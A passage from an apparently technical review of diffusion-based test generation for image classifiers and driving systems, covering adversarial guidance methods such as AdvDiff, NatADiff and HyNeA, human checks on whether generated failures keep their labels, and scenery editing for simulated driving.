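∇ log p(x_t | y, ỹ) = ∇ log p(x_t | y) + s · ∇ log p_f(ỹ | x_t)

Here p_f is the probability that the classifier f assigns to the wrong class ỹ, and s is the strength of the second term. The first term comes from the prompt, through classifier-free guidance, and keeps the image in class y. The second term moves the image towards anything that f labels ỹ.

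Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, worked out what this means for a single denoising step. An ordinary step draws the next image x from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ_t². Near μ, log p_f(ỹ | x) is roughly a straight line with slope g, so multiplying the two probabilities gives something proportional to

exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ_t² + (x − μ) · g)

Completing the square shows that this is another normal distribution with the same variance and a mean of μ + σ_t² · g. The attack therefore takes an ordinary step and adds s · σ_t² · g. AdvDiff also adjusts the initial noise. After finishing an image, it moves that noise along the gradient for the image and generates again, for five rounds on ImageNet.

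AdvDiffuser, another attack from 2023, also starts from an existing diffusion model. According to *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024), it adds adversarial perturbations at every denoising step. It computes them with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on pixels. Dai and colleagues object that PGD steps don't follow from the diffusion model's own sampling process and so damage the image. In their comparison on ImageNet, 99.8 per cent of AdvDiff's images fooled a ResNet-50, compared with 95.4 per cent of AdvDiffuser's. The Fréchet distance from real images was 16.2 for AdvDiff and 26.8 for AdvDiffuser, against 12.3 without an attack. But Dai and colleagues had to write their own version of AdvDiffuser, so the comparison depends partly on how well they reproduced it.

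*SD-NAE* (2023) uses the classifier's gradient to adjust only the vector for the class word in the prompt, leaving the denoising steps unchanged. A second loss term keeps that vector close to its original value, so that a prompt for a cat should still produce a cat. In *DiffAdvMAP*, Pan, Chen and Zhang (2025) still thought the images from diffusion attacks could look more natural.

### Getting a useful gradient from a noisy image

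For most of the denoising process, x_t is largely noise. A classifier trained on clean photographs gives almost arbitrary answers on it, so the classifier's gradient points in an almost arbitrary direction. Dai and colleagues found their guidance ineffective in the early steps for this reason. Dhariwal and Nichol addressed the problem by training a classifier on noisy images, but a tester can't do that because the aim is to test the classifier as it is.

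The remedy is to apply the classifier to the predicted clean image. The denoising network estimates the noise in x_t, so the program can solve the mixing formula for the original image:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t, y)) / √a_t

The program gives the estimate x̂_0 to the classifier and computes the gradient with respect to x_t by backpropagating through both the classifier and the denoising network. With Stable Diffusion, x̂_0 is a latent, which the program must first decode into pixels. The estimate is cruder than a finished image, particularly near the start of generation, so *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) leaves the classifier out until step 700 of 1,000.

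### Pixel attacks and natural errors

A bounded pixel attack adds a perturbation δ of limited size, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, to a photograph. A common limit, which Dai and colleagues also use, lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A person can hardly notice such a change, so the photograph's label still applies. A guided diffusion model has no such limit and often no original photograph, so only the prompt keeps the image consistent with its label.

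A natural adversarial example is an unaltered photograph that a classifier gets wrong. ImageNet-A is a collection of such photographs. A ResNet-50 labels one of them, a school bus beside snowbanks, as a snowplow. Collins and colleagues found that the model's gradient was concentrated on the bus and the snow, and they suggest that it has learned to associate vehicles next to snowbanks with snowplows. Different classifiers often learn the same misleading cues, so they tend to fail on the same photographs. A generated image can't be natural in this strict sense, so calling one "natural" means that it resembles such errors, with a plausible scene and a visible reason for the mistake.

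On its own, adversarial guidance produces few images like that. Collins and colleagues compared images generated with and without it and found almost no visible difference. They suspect that the diffusion model keeps the image close to real photographs while the classifier's gradient steers it to the nearest pattern that changes the prediction, much like a bounded pixel attack. This explanation fits their finding that the success rate of plain adversarial guidance against a ResNet-50 fell from 99.6 to 35.2 per cent when they averaged the classifier's predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of each image. Testers can learn little about how a classifier handles fog or snow from failures that disappear after cropping.

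### NatADiff

Collins and colleagues designed NatADiff to put something visible from the wrong class into the image. The method has three main parts.

**Augmented gradients.** The program makes several transformed copies of the predicted clean image, averages the classifier's raw scores over them and computes the gradient from the average. Rotation and cropping usually destroy fine pixel patterns but preserve a banana-like shape, so the contributions of the fine patterns tend to cancel out. The program then scales the gradient to length 1 to get a direction g.

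**Boundary guidance.** The diffusion model receives a second prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger". Let v_y be the difference that the prompt for the true class makes to the predicted noise, and v_both the difference that the double prompt makes. The noise estimate becomes

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) + (1 − μ) · ω · v_y + μ · ρ · v_both − s · √(1 − a_t) · g

Here μ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, not the mean, as it is in AdvDiff. When μ is 0, the double prompt has no effect. In the experiments, μ is 0.2 and both ω and ρ are 7.5, so the true class gets a weight of 6 and the double prompt a weight of 1.5.

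Pushing an image in two directions can make it look unlike anything real. Time-travel sampling gives the diffusion model a chance to correct this. Between steps 800 and 500, the program adds noise back after a denoising step and repeats the step, five times in all.

If the finished image doesn't fool the classifier, the program increases s and tries again, up to five attempts in total. The wrong class is either chosen at random or is the one whose name CLIP's text encoder places closest to the true class's name. Each image takes about 103 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 13.5 seconds for plain adversarial guidance.

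Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images per experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows results for gradients from a ResNet-50. The column for other classifiers averages over eight models not used in generation. The last two columns are Fréchet distances, where lower means more similar.

| Method | Error rate, ResNet-50 | Error rate, eight others | Distance to ImageNet | Distance to ImageNet-A |
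|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, no attack | 5.3% | 5.7% | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| PGD pixel attack | 99.4% | 7.3% | – | – |
| Plain guidance, random class | 99.6% | 31.4% | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| Plain guidance, similar class | 99.9% | 38.9% | 50.2 | 92.7 |
| NatADiff, random class | 96.9% | 51.8% | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar class | 99.3% | 64.3% | 51.4 | 95.9 |

All the attacks succeed against the classifier they use. The pixel attack hardly affects other classifiers, while NatADiff's images fool them more than half the time. NatADiff also loses less of its effect when the classifier averages its predictions over cropped and rotated copies of the image. When the target was a random wrong class, its success rate fell only from 96.9 to 85.7 per cent.

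However, the transfer figures lack a baseline, because the unattacked images in the table are photographs rather than ordinary Stable Diffusion images. Another experiment suggests that these classifiers often mislabel ordinary Stable Diffusion images too. With a very weak push (s = 20, 50 images), the ResNet-50 mislabelled 38 per cent of the images and the other eight classifiers averaged 33 per cent. The gradient had hardly any effect at that strength, so most of those errors probably came from the generator, like the empty plates described earlier, or from the double prompt. Some of the transfer in the table may have the same causes.

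The distances don't fully support the claim of naturalness either. Images generated with a random wrong class are closer to ImageNet-A than those from plain guidance, but their quality is lower. Images generated with a similar wrong class look better and transfer better, but they are no closer to ImageNet-A than ordinary photographs. DiffAttack, which perturbs the latent of an existing photograph, reached a distance of 76.8 without boundary guidance, so a low distance to ImageNet-A doesn't establish that an image contains misleading context.

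NatADiff had the most trouble with ViT-H, the largest classifier tested. When the wrong class was chosen at random, 98.5 per cent of the images fooled ViT-H, but many had visible artefacts and their distance to ImageNet rose to 88.0. Collins and colleagues accept that the artefacts inflated this success rate.

An ablation, using random wrong classes and a ResNet-50, also varied or removed parts of the method. Without the augmented gradients, average transfer to the other eight classifiers fell from 52 to 42 per cent. Without the double prompt it fell to 47 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for plain guidance. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the augmented gradients, time travel and longer classifier guidance, which covers only the last 200 steps in the plain version. The paper gives no separate figures for time travel. The wording of the double prompt made little difference.

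Raising μ to 0.5 increased transfer to 66 per cent and improved image quality scores. Collins and colleagues still kept μ at 0.2, because at higher values some images showed both objects and others showed only the wrong one. The classifier was right about the images that showed only the wrong object, but the success rate included them as classifier errors.

### Optimising a whole image at once

NatADiff acts on a rough estimate of the image at each step. HyNeA, which Weissl and colleagues published in 2026, generates the finished image first and then works back through every denoising step. It builds on ControlNet but trains its control network afresh for every test, without training images, whereas an ordinary ControlNet is trained once on many pairs of maps and images.

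The program first generates an image X of the required class from random noise and, for ImageNet and driving, checks that the system under test recognises the class. It then feeds that system's own output into the control network in place of an edge map. With this input, the program generates a new image X′, runs the system under test on it and computes

L = ‖X′ − X‖_F + CE(f(X′), ỹ)

The first term is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, which discourages large changes. The second is the cross-entropy, −log p_f(ỹ | X′), which falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the chosen wrong class. The program computes how each weight in the control network affects L, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce L, and generates a new image, repeating this until the classifier's answer changes. The gradient has to pass through the classifier, the decoder and the whole denoising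 chain. Storing all the intermediate results would take too much memory, so the program keeps some and recalculates the rest.

Weissl and colleagues tried HyNeA on these tasks, with ten tests per class or attribute for each system:

- ten ImageNet classes, including sharks, rays, chickens and pizza, with three classifiers;
- ten facial attributes, such as glasses or a smile, with one classifier;
- five kinds of object in road scenes, with the detector YOLOv8.

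The loss changes slightly with the task. For the detector, it averages the cross-entropy over the five most confident detections, because averaging over thousands would leave almost no signal for any one of them.

HyNeA changed the system's answer in every test. A genetic search over a diffusion model's latent vectors did as well on ImageNet, but succeeded in only 47 per cent of tests on faces and 72 per cent on road scenes. HyNeA also controlled the errors better. On ImageNet, the system's new answer under HyNeA was always one of the two classes it had originally ranked most likely, whereas under the genetic search it was some other class in at least 75 per cent of tests.

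On ImageNet, HyNeA ran the system under test 17 to 25 times per failure on average, compared with 282 to 700 times for the genetic search and about 2,500 for Mimicry, which searches the latent space of a GAN. The difference in time is much smaller, because each HyNeA run includes a backward pass through the diffusion model. HyNeA took 64 to 98 seconds per ImageNet test, against 109 to 121 for Mimicry. It took 113 seconds on road scenes and 221 on faces, where Mimicry took only 52 seconds but almost never succeeded. These times vary a lot from test to test, and with very small learning rates a single test could take 20 minutes.

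### Steering by coverage

A tester can also steer generation towards new behaviour in the network, rather than towards a wrong class. Coverage-guided fuzzing, which comes from ordinary software testing, keeps a changed input if it makes the program do something new. For neural networks, the usual measure is neuron coverage, which DeepXplore introduced. *CAGFuzz* (2019), which used it to direct a generative model, defines it as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold across the test inputs. An image that activates a previously uncovered neuron stays in the pool for further changes, as *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes. GenFuzzer combines coverage with a fidelity threshold, which sets a minimum quality for generated images. Some such limit is necessary because a badly damaged image can also activate new neurons.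 Activating a new neuron doesn't mean that the classifier has made an error, so the tester still has to check its answer.

### When the "error" is correct

If the gradient pushes an image towards class B, the image may come to show B, and the classifier is then right to label it B. The adversarial formula doesn't rule this out, because it rewards any image that the classifier labels B, including images that do show B. If the classifier were perfect, it would label only images of B as B, so every "successful" attack on it would have changed the image's correct label. A success rate near 100 per cent therefore can't show whether the classifier is weak or the generator draws the wrong thing.

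Only the prompt and the mildness of the steering keep an image true to its intended label, and only people can check whether they were enough. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) reported an early check on GAN images, in which three crowd workers labelled each of 4,800 attacked images of scenes and objects. Their majority vote matched the intended label for 99.7 per cent of images with small changes of detail and 98.7 per cent of those with coarser changes of style. Such checks remained uncommon. *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024) surveyed attacks that do not limit the size of the change to an image, and found that they needed more human evaluation.

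Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to check whether AdvDiff's handwritten digits still matched their labels. The participants judged that the label had changed in 102 of 1,000 cases, compared with 425 of 1,000 for a GAN attack. So even on digits, about a tenth of the classifier's supposed errors were probably correct answers. The paper makes its main claims about ImageNet but has no such study for it.

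Collins and colleagues did test ImageNet images, showing each of 22 people 60 NatADiff images from 148 classes that they considered easy to recognise. They asked whether each image contained the true class, the wrong class or neither. People chose the true class in 91 per cent of cases, the wrong class in 7 per cent and neither in 2 per cent. They could not report that an image contained both objects, which is a known effect of boundary guidance. The images also came only from the attack on ResNet-50, not from the attack on ViT-H that produced the visible artefacts.

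The 9 per cent of images that no longer show their labelled class are a small share next to a success rate of 97 to 99 per cent, but they matter more for transfer. Every good classifier should answer "B" for an image that really shows class B, so these images transfer better than real errors do. When the wrong class was similar to the true one, 45 per cent of the images NatADiff generated to attack ResNet-50 also fooled ViT-H. If that 45 per cent included the entire 9 per cent, changed labels would account for a fifth of the result.

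For HyNeA, Weissl and colleagues used two sets of ten ImageNet images and received 11 valid responses for one set and 9 for the other. Respondents confirmed the original class in 79 per cent of cases, against 46 per cent for the genetic search and 29 per cent for Mimicry. They rated HyNeA's realism at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement between respondents was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 1 is perfect). The 79 per cent is hard to interpret because respondents did not rate the original images. The ten classes include three kinds of shark and two kinds of ray, and some people would probably have failed to confirm a tiger shark in an unaltered photograph. Even so, the 100 per cent success rate doesn't establish that every failure was genuine.

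Whether an image looks real is separate from whether its label is correct. In *SCOOTER* (2025), people rated images from six attacks, including three based on diffusion, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Images from one of the better attacks averaged −1.06, although earlier papers had described such changes as imperceptible.

Nobody checked HyNeA's faces and road scenes in this way, and the objection is stronger for them. The reported success rate counts how often the system's answer changed from its answer on the original image, not how often the new answer was wrong. Weissl and colleagues say HyNeA can make a facial attribute appear or disappear. If it removes a pair of glasses and the classifier stops reporting glasses, the test counts as a failure even though the classifier is correct.

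## How often does a generated image no longer match its label?

AdvDiff, NatADiff and HyNeA each included a small user study, but Maryam and colleagues had people look at all 1,819 misclassified images that their searches produced. Only 634 of them (35 per cent) were recognisable to people and still showed the class on their label.

### A genetic search over latent vectors

The study covers five tasks: handwritten digits, photographed house numbers, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of animals and vehicles), and the ImageNet classes "teddy bear" and "pizza". For each task, it uses a VAE, a GAN and an adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5. The search algorithm is always the same, which makes the generators easier to compare.

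The search starts from a seed latent vector. For the VAE, this is the code of a real, labelled test image. For the other two it is a random vector, accompanied by a class label for the GAN or a prompt for the diffusion model. If the classifier already gets the seed image wrong, the program discards it. Otherwise it makes 25 variants by adding noise:

z_new = z + δ · ε

Here ε is random noise and δ is the step size. The program generates an image x from each variant, runs the classifier on it and computes a fitness value:

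fitness(x) = σ_expected(x) − max σ_i(x), over all other classes i

The σ values are the classifier's confidences, which add up to 1. If "teddy bear" gets 0.60 and the next class 0.30, the fitness is 0.30. If a variant changes these to 0.41 and 0.45, the fitness is −0.04. A wrong class now has the highest confidence, so the search stops and returns that image.

Until that happens, the ten variants with the lowest fitness survive each round. To replace the other 15, the program cuts two survivors at the same random point, joins the first part of one to the second part of the other and adds noise again. If the best fitness hasn't changed, the program doubles δ. It keeps the latent values within a range observed during the generator's training, because extreme values tend to produce unrealistic images. The search stops after at most 250 rounds.

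Like adversarial guidance, the fitness formula rewards a teddy bear that turns into a dog. With the diffusion model, the prompt is the main safeguard against such a change. Maryam and colleagues used a guidance scale of 3.5 for the seeds but only 1.4 for the variants. They write that this choice helps keep the label during the search, although a lower scale normally makes the label harder to keep.

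### From misclassified images to genuine failures

Maryam and colleagues recruited 364 assessors through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and two of them chose what each image showed from a list. For digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, the list had the ten classes and an option for images outside the domain. For ImageNet, it had the expected class, the eight classes the classifier predicted most often, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". They didn't use automated validity checks, which test whether an image resembles the training data but not whether its label is right.

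This table shows what happened to the diffusion model's images at each filter. An image counted as valid if both assessors gave it a class within the domain. The starting value of δ was a ten-thousandth (low) or a thousandth (high) of the range of the latent values.

| Task | Starting step | Misclassified | Valid | Label kept | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | low | 44 | 20 | 6 | 14% |
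| Handwritten digits | high | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| House numbers | low | 66 | 26 | 15 | 23% |
| House numbers | high | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | low | 78 | 47 | 29 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10 | high | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| Teddy bear | low | 86 | 79 | 39 | 45% |
| Teddy bear | high | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
| Pizza | low | 71 | 70 | 65 | 92% |
| Pizza | high | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

The teddy bear images nearly always showed a recognisable object, but in about half of the valid images it was no longer a teddy bear. A validity check alone would have passed 79 of the 86 images at the low step without detecting any label mismatches. With the digits, some images were invalid, and some of the valid ones no longer matched their labels.

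These shares make the generated images look slightly worse than they are. Maryam and colleagues say that they excluded images on which the two assessors disagreed about validity, but their percentages still use all misclassified images as the base. A disputed image therefore counts as invalid, and the paper doesn't give the number of disputes. At the extreme, if all 24 digits missing from the "valid" column at the low step were disputed, leaving them out would raise the genuine share from 14 to 30 per cent. The same correction would raise the share for teddy bears from 45 to at most 49 per cent and would change nothing for pizza at the high step.

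The diffusion model did worst of the three generators on digits. At the high step, 12 of its 87 failures were genuine, compared with 42 of 96 for the GAN and 36 of 99 for the VAE. On CIFAR-10, only 5 of the GAN's 69 failures were genuine. The VAE had the highest genuine share on teddy bears (9 of 14 at each step), but the classifier had recognised only 14 of its 100 seeds.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or label preservation. This roughly holds across the table, except for house numbers, where genuine failures fell from 15 of 66 to 4 of 95. The doubling rule may also hide some of the difference, because four rounds without progress make a low step 16 times as large, larger than the high step's starting value.

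Diffusion's slower image generation adds up over a search. A low-step search for one teddy bear took 48 rounds on average. At 25 images per round and 1.95 seconds per image, that is about 39 minutes if the program generates the images one at a time. The GAN needed twice as many rounds but took less than a minute. The diffusion model took about 88 minutes per genuine failure, and the GAN took about three. The gap was smaller at the high step, where the diffusion model took roughly ten minutes and the GAN roughly 50 seconds.

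Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues later released the benchmark as a tool with a graphical interface in *GIFTbench* (2026). They describe diffusion models as up to ten times slower than the alternatives, but in the original study diffusion was 94 times slower than the GAN on ImageNet and about 3,600 times slower than the VAE on digits. The *GIFTbench* paper warns that some of the failures may be invalid or no longer match their label, and that only validated images are a reliable basis for judging robustness or for retraining. Weissl and colleagues used the benchmark for the genetic search they compared with HyNeA.

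### Why searching for failures collects wrong labels

Part of the problem would exist even if the generator rarely made mistakes. Let B mean that an image doesn't show the class on its label, and F that the classifier's answer differs from the label. Bayes' rule gives

P(B | F) = P(F | B) · P(B) / P(F)

P(F | B) is close to 1, because if a classifier correctly identifies what the image shows, its output will differ from a wrong label. For a good classifier P(F) is small, and dividing by it means that wrong labels make up a much larger share of failures than of all images.

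Suppose that 5 per cent of the generated images have a wrong label, and that the classifier disagrees with the label on 95 per cent of those and on 2 per cent of the rest. It then appears to fail on 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.0665 of all images, and 0.0475 / 0.0665, or 71 per cent, of those images have a wrong label. If a better classifier gets only 1 per cent of the correctly labelled images wrong, wrong labels account for 83 per cent of its apparent failures, so the share of failures that are real shrinks as the tested model improves.

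The diffusion results broadly fit this. The digit classifier is 99.5 per cent accurate on its own dataset and the ImageNet classifier 75 per cent, and genuine failures were far more common on ImageNet. But with the GAN, the share of failures that were genuine was much higher on digits than on CIFAR-10, although the CIFAR-10 classifier is less accurate. That share evidently also depends heavily on how well the generator draws the class.

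Label mismatch is a bigger problem in a search than the formula suggests, because a search generates many images and keeps the first one that causes an error. Over 250 rounds, the genetic search can try 3,760 variants of one seed. If one variant in 1,000 had lost its label, a full search would almost certainly find one and stop there, unless it had found a genuine failure first. Maryam and colleagues asked people only about misclassified images, not about the seeds or the variants that the classifier got right. P(B) is therefore unknown, and so is how much of the label mismatch came from the search rather than from the generator.

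One remedy is to keep the search out of unusual parts of the latent space. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) tests this by pulling each latent vector towards typical values. A factor ψ sets the strength of the pull, and ψ = 1 leaves the vector unchanged. On handwritten digits, two assessors confirmed 11 of 25 failures (44 per cent) at ψ = 1 and 80 per cent at ψ = 0.6. Without regularisation, each confirmed failure took 42 seeds. The best setting was also 0.6 for CIFAR-10, but 0.5 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Like strong guidance, regularisation produces more typical images and fewer of the odd cases that a tester wants.

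### Can both of DILLEMA's figures be right?

In *DILLEMA*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025) edited real photographs without searching for failures first. They asked people whether the edited images still matched their labels, both for a random sample and for images that a classifier got wrong, so the two mismatch rates can be compared through Bayes' rule.

DILLEMA has five steps:

1. A captioning model, BLIP-2, describes the photograph, for example as "a yellow bird on a twig".
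2. A language model, LLaMA-2, lists words in the caption that could change without changing the correct answer.
3. LLaMA-2 suggests alternatives for those words.
4. It writes a counterfactual caption, which describes the scene as it would be after the change: "a blue bird on a twig".
5. ControlNet generates a new image from this caption and an edge map of the original photograph.

Baresi and colleagues made five versions each of 25,000 ImageNet photographs. ResNet18, a small image classifier, misclassified 53.29 per cent of the 125,000 resulting images. In the human study, five crowd workers judged each image, and at least four had to agree. They confirmed the label for 299 of 300 randomly chosen images (99.7 per cent), but for only 82.7 per cent of 100 images that ResNet18 had misclassified. Some of those 100 probably dropped out for lack of agreement, since 82.7 per cent of 100 isn't a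 whole number; 81 of 98 would give that percentage.

A lower figure for the misclassified images is what the selection effect predicts, but this drop is too large. If 17.3 per cent of the failures have a wrong label, and failures make up 53.29 per cent of all images, then

P(B) ≥ P(B | F) · P(F) = 0.173 × 0.533 = 0.092

At least 9 per cent of all the images should therefore have a wrong label, even if every image that ResNet18 got right was labelled correctly. A random sample of 300 should have contained about 28 mislabelled images, but it contained one. Conversely, if only one image in 300 has a wrong label, at most 0.6 per cent of the failures can be mislabelled.

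Sampling error doesn't explain the gap. With one bad image in 300, the true share could plausibly be as high as 1.8 per cent, which would allow about 3.5 per cent among the failures, but the plausible range for the misclassified set starts at about 10 per cent. The two figures therefore can't both be right if the samples were random and the question was the same. Baresi and colleagues report using two types of question, one for overall validity and one to check whether people could still interpret the misclassified images. The 100 images may also not have been a random sample of the failures.

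Details in a master's thesis by Mas'udi (2023), a co-author of the DILLEMA paper, suggest that even 82.7 per cent is too high for the labels that ResNet18 has to predict. In his example, a yellow bird becomes a blue one, and he writes that both versions should still be classified as "Bird". But ImageNet has no "Bird" class. It labels birds by species, which people often tell apart by colour. ResNet18 correctly classified all the original house finches but only 14.4 per cent of the edited ones, and it labelled 26.4 per cent of the edited ones as goldfinches. Its accuracy was even lower on several edited dog breeds, including Norwegian elkhounds, where it fell from 96 to 0.8 per cent. But it was still 96 per cent accurate on edited zebras and 96.8 per cent accurate on edited pool tables.

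A caption such as "a bird" or "a dog", combined with an edge map, was probably not enough to preserve the species or breed. A classifier with a general weakness on generated images would have trouble with zebras too. Mas'udi lists supplying the dataset's labels to the pipeline as future work. All five edits of a photograph could also share a caption, so if it omitted the species, all five might not match their label. He reports that ResNet18 misclassified all five edits for 25 per cent of the photographs it had originally classified correctly.

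A crowd worker asked to confirm "bird" will accept a blue finch, while one asked to choose between finches may not. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark with gradually increasing snow or cartoon style, gives annotators a middle option for such cases. They see the class name and choose "class", "partly class" or "not class", using "partly class" for images that fit the name but that they aren't sure about. A test's genuine failure rate can change a lot depending on how the tester counts these images.

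The thesis also changes the comparison with ordinary photographs. The paper gives ResNet18's error rate on the originals as 5.26 per cent, but Mas'udi reports an accuracy of 78.97 per cent, with 5,257 errors in what should be 25,000 images. The true error rate was therefore about 21 per cent. The paper's figures for the two larger ResNets are also too low by a factor of four. Averaged over the three classifiers, errors were about 3.8 times as common on the edited images as on the originals, rather than 15 times.

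Retraining on images that no longer match their labels can teach a classifier the wrong labels. After Mas'udi retrained ResNet18 on the original and edited images together, its accuracy on the edited images rose from 47 to 99.8 per cent. If 9 per cent of the edited images' labels were wrong, the classifier must have learned most of those wrong labels to score that high.

Baresi and colleagues also made 10,000 test images from SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset, and showed people a random sample of 100. They asked only whether the main elements were still there, not whether the road had changed shape, which can also spoil such a test. Workers confirmed the vehicles in all 24 images where they reached agreement, the road in 98.9 per cent, and pedestrians in 84.6 per cent (11 of 13 images). Thirteen images are too few for a reliable rate, but one would expect images generated from an edge map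 and a new caption to lose small figures such as pedestrians first.

### Edits to the object and edits around it

The blue finch image stopped matching its label because the edit succeeded. Editing the background should be safer, because it can affect a bird's label only through a side effect, such as redrawing or covering the bird. *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence on this from an early human study, although the models in it are now old. Twenty doctoral students gave edited images separate scores from 0 to 5 for making the requested change, keeping everything else as it was, and overall validity. Each kind of edit had 50 original images and two raters.

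InstructPix2Pix edited the pictures directly from the instruction. In the other method, a vision-language model such as GPT-4V first described how the edited picture should look, and Stable Diffusion then generated that picture. This table shows the first two scores for InstructPix2Pix and for the second method with GPT-4V.

| Edit | GPT-4V: change made | GPT-4V: rest kept | InstructPix2Pix: change made | InstructPix2Pix: rest kept |
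|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes on a dog | 2.3 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Bionic legs on a dog | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Glasses on a dog | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Library behind a dog | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Snow, general photographs | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| Snow, street scenes | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

With GPT-4V, edits to the dog preserved the rest of the picture slightly better than edits to the surroundings, with average scores of 3.1 and 2.6. Snow and new backgrounds cover most of the image, so the generator has more to redraw. InstructPix2Pix preserved the rest of the picture almost perfectly in the snow edits because it usually added no snow. When it did change the background, its preservation score fell to 3.0. So an edit could change the object even when the instruction didn't mention it.

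The scores don't directly measure whether an image still matches its label. The label was the dog's breed, and nobody asked the raters to name it. The score for keeping the rest of the image unchanged also leaves out any damage from the requested change itself, such as clothes hiding the coat that people use to recognise the breed.

Wang and colleagues also ran three ImageNet classifiers on the edited images. For the four dog edits, across all four systems in the study, ConvNeXt's error rate closely tracked the score for keeping the rest of the image. The six combinations of edit and system that scored 3.3 or higher had error rates below 5 per cent, while the ten that scored 3.1 or lower had rates from 5.2 to 11.2 per cent. Larger edits may be harder for the classifier, but some of those errors probably occurred because the dog no longer looked like its breed. Adding snow to general photographs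 didn't follow this pattern. With the vision-language models, these edits scored only 2.3 to 2.7 but caused errors in less than 5 per cent of images. Many of those photographs had labels broader than a dog's breed, which are more likely to remain correct after an edit.

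## How are weather, light and scenery changed in driving images?

Driving tests usually keep the road and the people on it in place and change the weather, light or landscape. Testers choose these changes from the system's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. According to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), these conditions include limits on weather, place and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. ISO (2023) sets rules for writing an ODD as a hierarchy of static and dynamic conditions. An ODD might cover driving on two-lane country roads in daylight, below 80 km/h, in any weather except snow and thick fog.

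Someone then has to check that the system works throughout that domain. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum has approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal for such a regulation, which requires virtual, track and real-world testing. Recorded driving data covers only the weather on the days it was recorded. A simulator can rerun the same road, but only in conditions its developers have built. The Udacity simulator, which researchers often use for lane keeping, offers several times of day plus rain, snow and fog. Adding a desert or a dust storm means modelling it by hand.

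### New scenery for a simulated car

In their driving study, Baresi and colleagues used diffusion models to add scenery that the simulator lacked. The simulator renders the view from the car's camera, and a network changes the scenery to, for example, a desert. The driving system receives only the altered image and chooses a steering command. The simulator applies that command to the car on the original simulated road, calculates where the car goes and renders the next view. The car can therefore leave the lane or hit something in the simulation, and the simulator detects exactly when it does.

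They drew up 52 conditions covering weather, seasons, times of day, landscapes, cities and countries. They compared three editing methods from the first section for producing these conditions: instruction editing with InstructPix2Pix, inpainting around a protected road, and inpainting with refinement, which here used 50 per cent noise and a ControlNet edge map. For InstructPix2Pix, they set the image scale to 2, above the range its developers recommend, to keep more of the original road.

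An edit can still widen the road, bend it or add a junction. To catch this, a segmentation network marks the road pixels in the original and edited pictures, and the program scores how similar the two marked areas are. A score of 1 means they are identical, and the program discards any picture that scores below 0.9. Baresi and colleagues chose that threshold by comparing 150 simulator images of straight roads, left turns and right turns. The check rejected about 48 per cent of the instruction edits, 12 per cent of the refined pictures and less than 1 per cent of the inpainted ones.

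To test the check, they showed people 108 pairs of original and edited pictures and asked whether the road had the same shape and direction. The program had accepted half of the pairs and rejected the rest. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs.

| | People: same road | People: different road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program accepted | 48 | 3 | 51 |
| Program rejected | 16 | 20 | 36 |
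| Total | 64 | 23 | 87 |

Baresi and colleagues report a false positive rate of 3 per cent, or 3 of 87 pairs. But only 23 pairs showed a different road, and the program accepted 3 of those, or 13 per cent. This figure depends on the sample, because half the sampled pairs contained pictures the program had rejected, a far larger share than inpainting produces. A tester works only with accepted pictures, and 3 of the 51 accepted pairs (6 per cent) had the wrong road. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 1 to 16 per cent. The table also leaves out most of the difficult cases, the 21 pairs on which people could not agree, and the program had rejected 18 of these.

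### A faster copy of the editor

The diffusion models took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per picture. A simulation of 2,000 steps normally takes 15.7 minutes, and editing every frame increased that to between 53 and 77 minutes. Instruction editing was the quickest per picture but took the longest overall, because the program had to redo so many rejected edits. Diffusion models can also generate quite different scenery in consecutive frames.

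Baresi and colleagues therefore used knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. The small network was a CycleGAN, which learns to translate pictures from one collection into the style of another. They trained a separate CycleGAN for each condition and editing method, on 2,000 pairs of simulator images and diffusion edits. Each one edits a picture in 12 milliseconds, so a simulation takes 16.0 minutes, about 2 per cent longer than without editing.

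The 2 per cent doesn't include training. Training all 36 networks in the study took more than 150 hours on graphics cards, or about four hours each. A network saves that much time in four to seven simulations, so distillation saves time overall when the same condition is tested repeatedly. It also makes the scenery steadier from frame to frame.

Using the CycleGAN also weakens one safeguard. In diffusion inpainting, the mask guarantees that the road stays the same. The CycleGAN redraws the whole picture without a mask, so only the 0.9 check protects the road during a simulation. People in the survey judged pictures from the diffusion models, but nobody similarly judged the CycleGAN pictures used in the simulations.

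### Six hundred failures

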